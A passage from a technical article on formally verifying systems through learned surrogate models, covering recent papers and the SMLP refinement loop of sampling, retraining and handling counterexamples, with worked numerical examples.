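A surrogate is a learned model that stands in for a system that is harder to evaluate. The margin argument works well when the true system is known. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) studies systems in which nearby trajectories draw together over time. Its experiment fits a quadratic surrogate to observations of a system without using the system's known equations. It then subtracts the surrogate from those equations and proves a bound on the difference over the whole region. If the margin proved for the surrogate is large enough to absorb this bound, the result also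 holds for the true system. The paper limits this to benchmarks with known equations and noise-free data. An engineer who had the exact equations of a circuit board wouldn't need a learned model to obtain guarantees about those equations, except perhaps to save time.

Without such equations, recent work mostly verifies only the surrogate. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) verifies controllers that act on camera images, such as one for emergency braking, by replacing the camera with a learned image generator. Its generators reproduced unseen frames more faithfully than earlier generators did, and the method resolved all of one benchmark, of which an earlier verifier had left 38% unresolved. The guarantees hold for the surrogate, and the paper states that no formal guarantee connects it to the real camera.

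*Reduced-Order Models* (2026) notes that classical linear reduced-order models, which replace a large set of physical equations with a much smaller one, came with error bounds that an engineer could calculate before using the model. It finds no accepted equivalent for neural networks that predict how a system changes over time. A designer might therefore prefer a less flexible model with a known error bound to a network that is more accurate on average.

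When the training data come from a simulator, e must also cover the simulator's own errors. Engineers often check programs that solve partial differential equations, such as those describing fields and heat flow, by refining the grid of points on which the program calculates and seeing whether the answer converges. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026) points out that a program solving the wrong equations can converge just as well, and that a learned surrogate has no grid to refine. If a board is simulated with the wrong permittivity, M could match the simulator perfectly and still be wrong about every board the factory makes. The Intel data avoid this problem because the lab measured real hardware.

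### The refinement loop

Since e is rarely known, SMLP's developers recommend improving the model where it matters. The manual by Brauße and colleagues describes a loop in which the engineer returns to the real system after each check.

If the check passes, the engineer samples the device inside the stability region, as the lab did for the h1 data. If a sample violates the assertion, the model is wrong there. The engineer adds the new measurements to the training data, retrains the model and runs the check again. The new samples all lie in the region of interest, so the model can become accurate there without the effort of improving it everywhere.

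If the check fails, the engineer measures the device at the counterexample. If the device also violates the assertion, the design has a real fault. If the device satisfies the assertion, the counterexample came from an error in the model, and the engineer adds the measurement to the training data.

Measuring a counterexample is difficult because a technician can't set the knobs exactly. Suppose the two-neuron model predicts a failure at p' = 2.01, where its output is 0.99, and the equipment can set p' only to within 0.2. The actual setting could be 1.85, where the model predicts 1.15, so a measured output above 1 would not be evidence against the model. If the technician aims for p' = 2.5 instead, the actual setting lies between 2.3 and 2.7, where the model predicts at most 0.7, so a measured output above 1 would show that the model is wrong.

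Stable counterexamples are useful because the equipment cannot be set exactly. The assertion fails throughout a region around a stable counterexample, and that region should be at least as large as the error in setting the equipment. The engineer can use the solver to find a stable counterexample directly, or certify that the assertion fails throughout the region around an ordinary one.

The manual also allows the user to strengthen the assertion or shrink the radius. Strengthening the assertion repeats the margin argument with a guessed value in place of e. Shrinking the radius makes the check easier to pass, but the result covers fewer of the devices the factory will make, unless the factory also tightens its tolerances.

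A device might match the two-neuron network except for a dip centred on p' = 1.2, where the model predicts 1.8 and the device gives 0.6. The dip shrinks to zero 0.05 away on either side. With p* = 0.5 and radius 1, the model passes, although the assertion is false for the device on about 1.7% of the region. If the lab measures 100 random settings, at least one will probably fall in the dip. Retraining should then lower the model's output near 1.2, and the next check should fail there. The designer can then move p* down to 0.1, where the region ends at 1.1.

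But there is a 19% chance that all 100 samples miss the dip. The loop then ends with the assertion verified on the model and no violation among the measurements, even though the device violates the assertion. More samples reduce this chance but don't eliminate it.

Retraining can also introduce new errors, since adjusting a network's weights to fit one place may change its predictions elsewhere. The earlier proof applies only to the earlier model, so the engineer has to repeat the check after every retraining. The final measurements should also be new, because a model usually fits its training samples, and agreement with them is poor evidence about the rest of the region. If 100 new random samples contain no violation, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that less than about 3% of the region violates the assertion. This bound depends only on the device measurements, so it holds even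 if M is inaccurate.

Brauße and colleagues acknowledge in the manual that an assertion proved on the model may still fail on the system. *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems* (2026), a review of the wider field, calls for reliable error estimates for this kind of model updating and notes that judging a surrogate's performance depends heavily on the problem. The 2020 study shows how much the loop may have to correct in its first round, but does not report how many regions survived after retraining.
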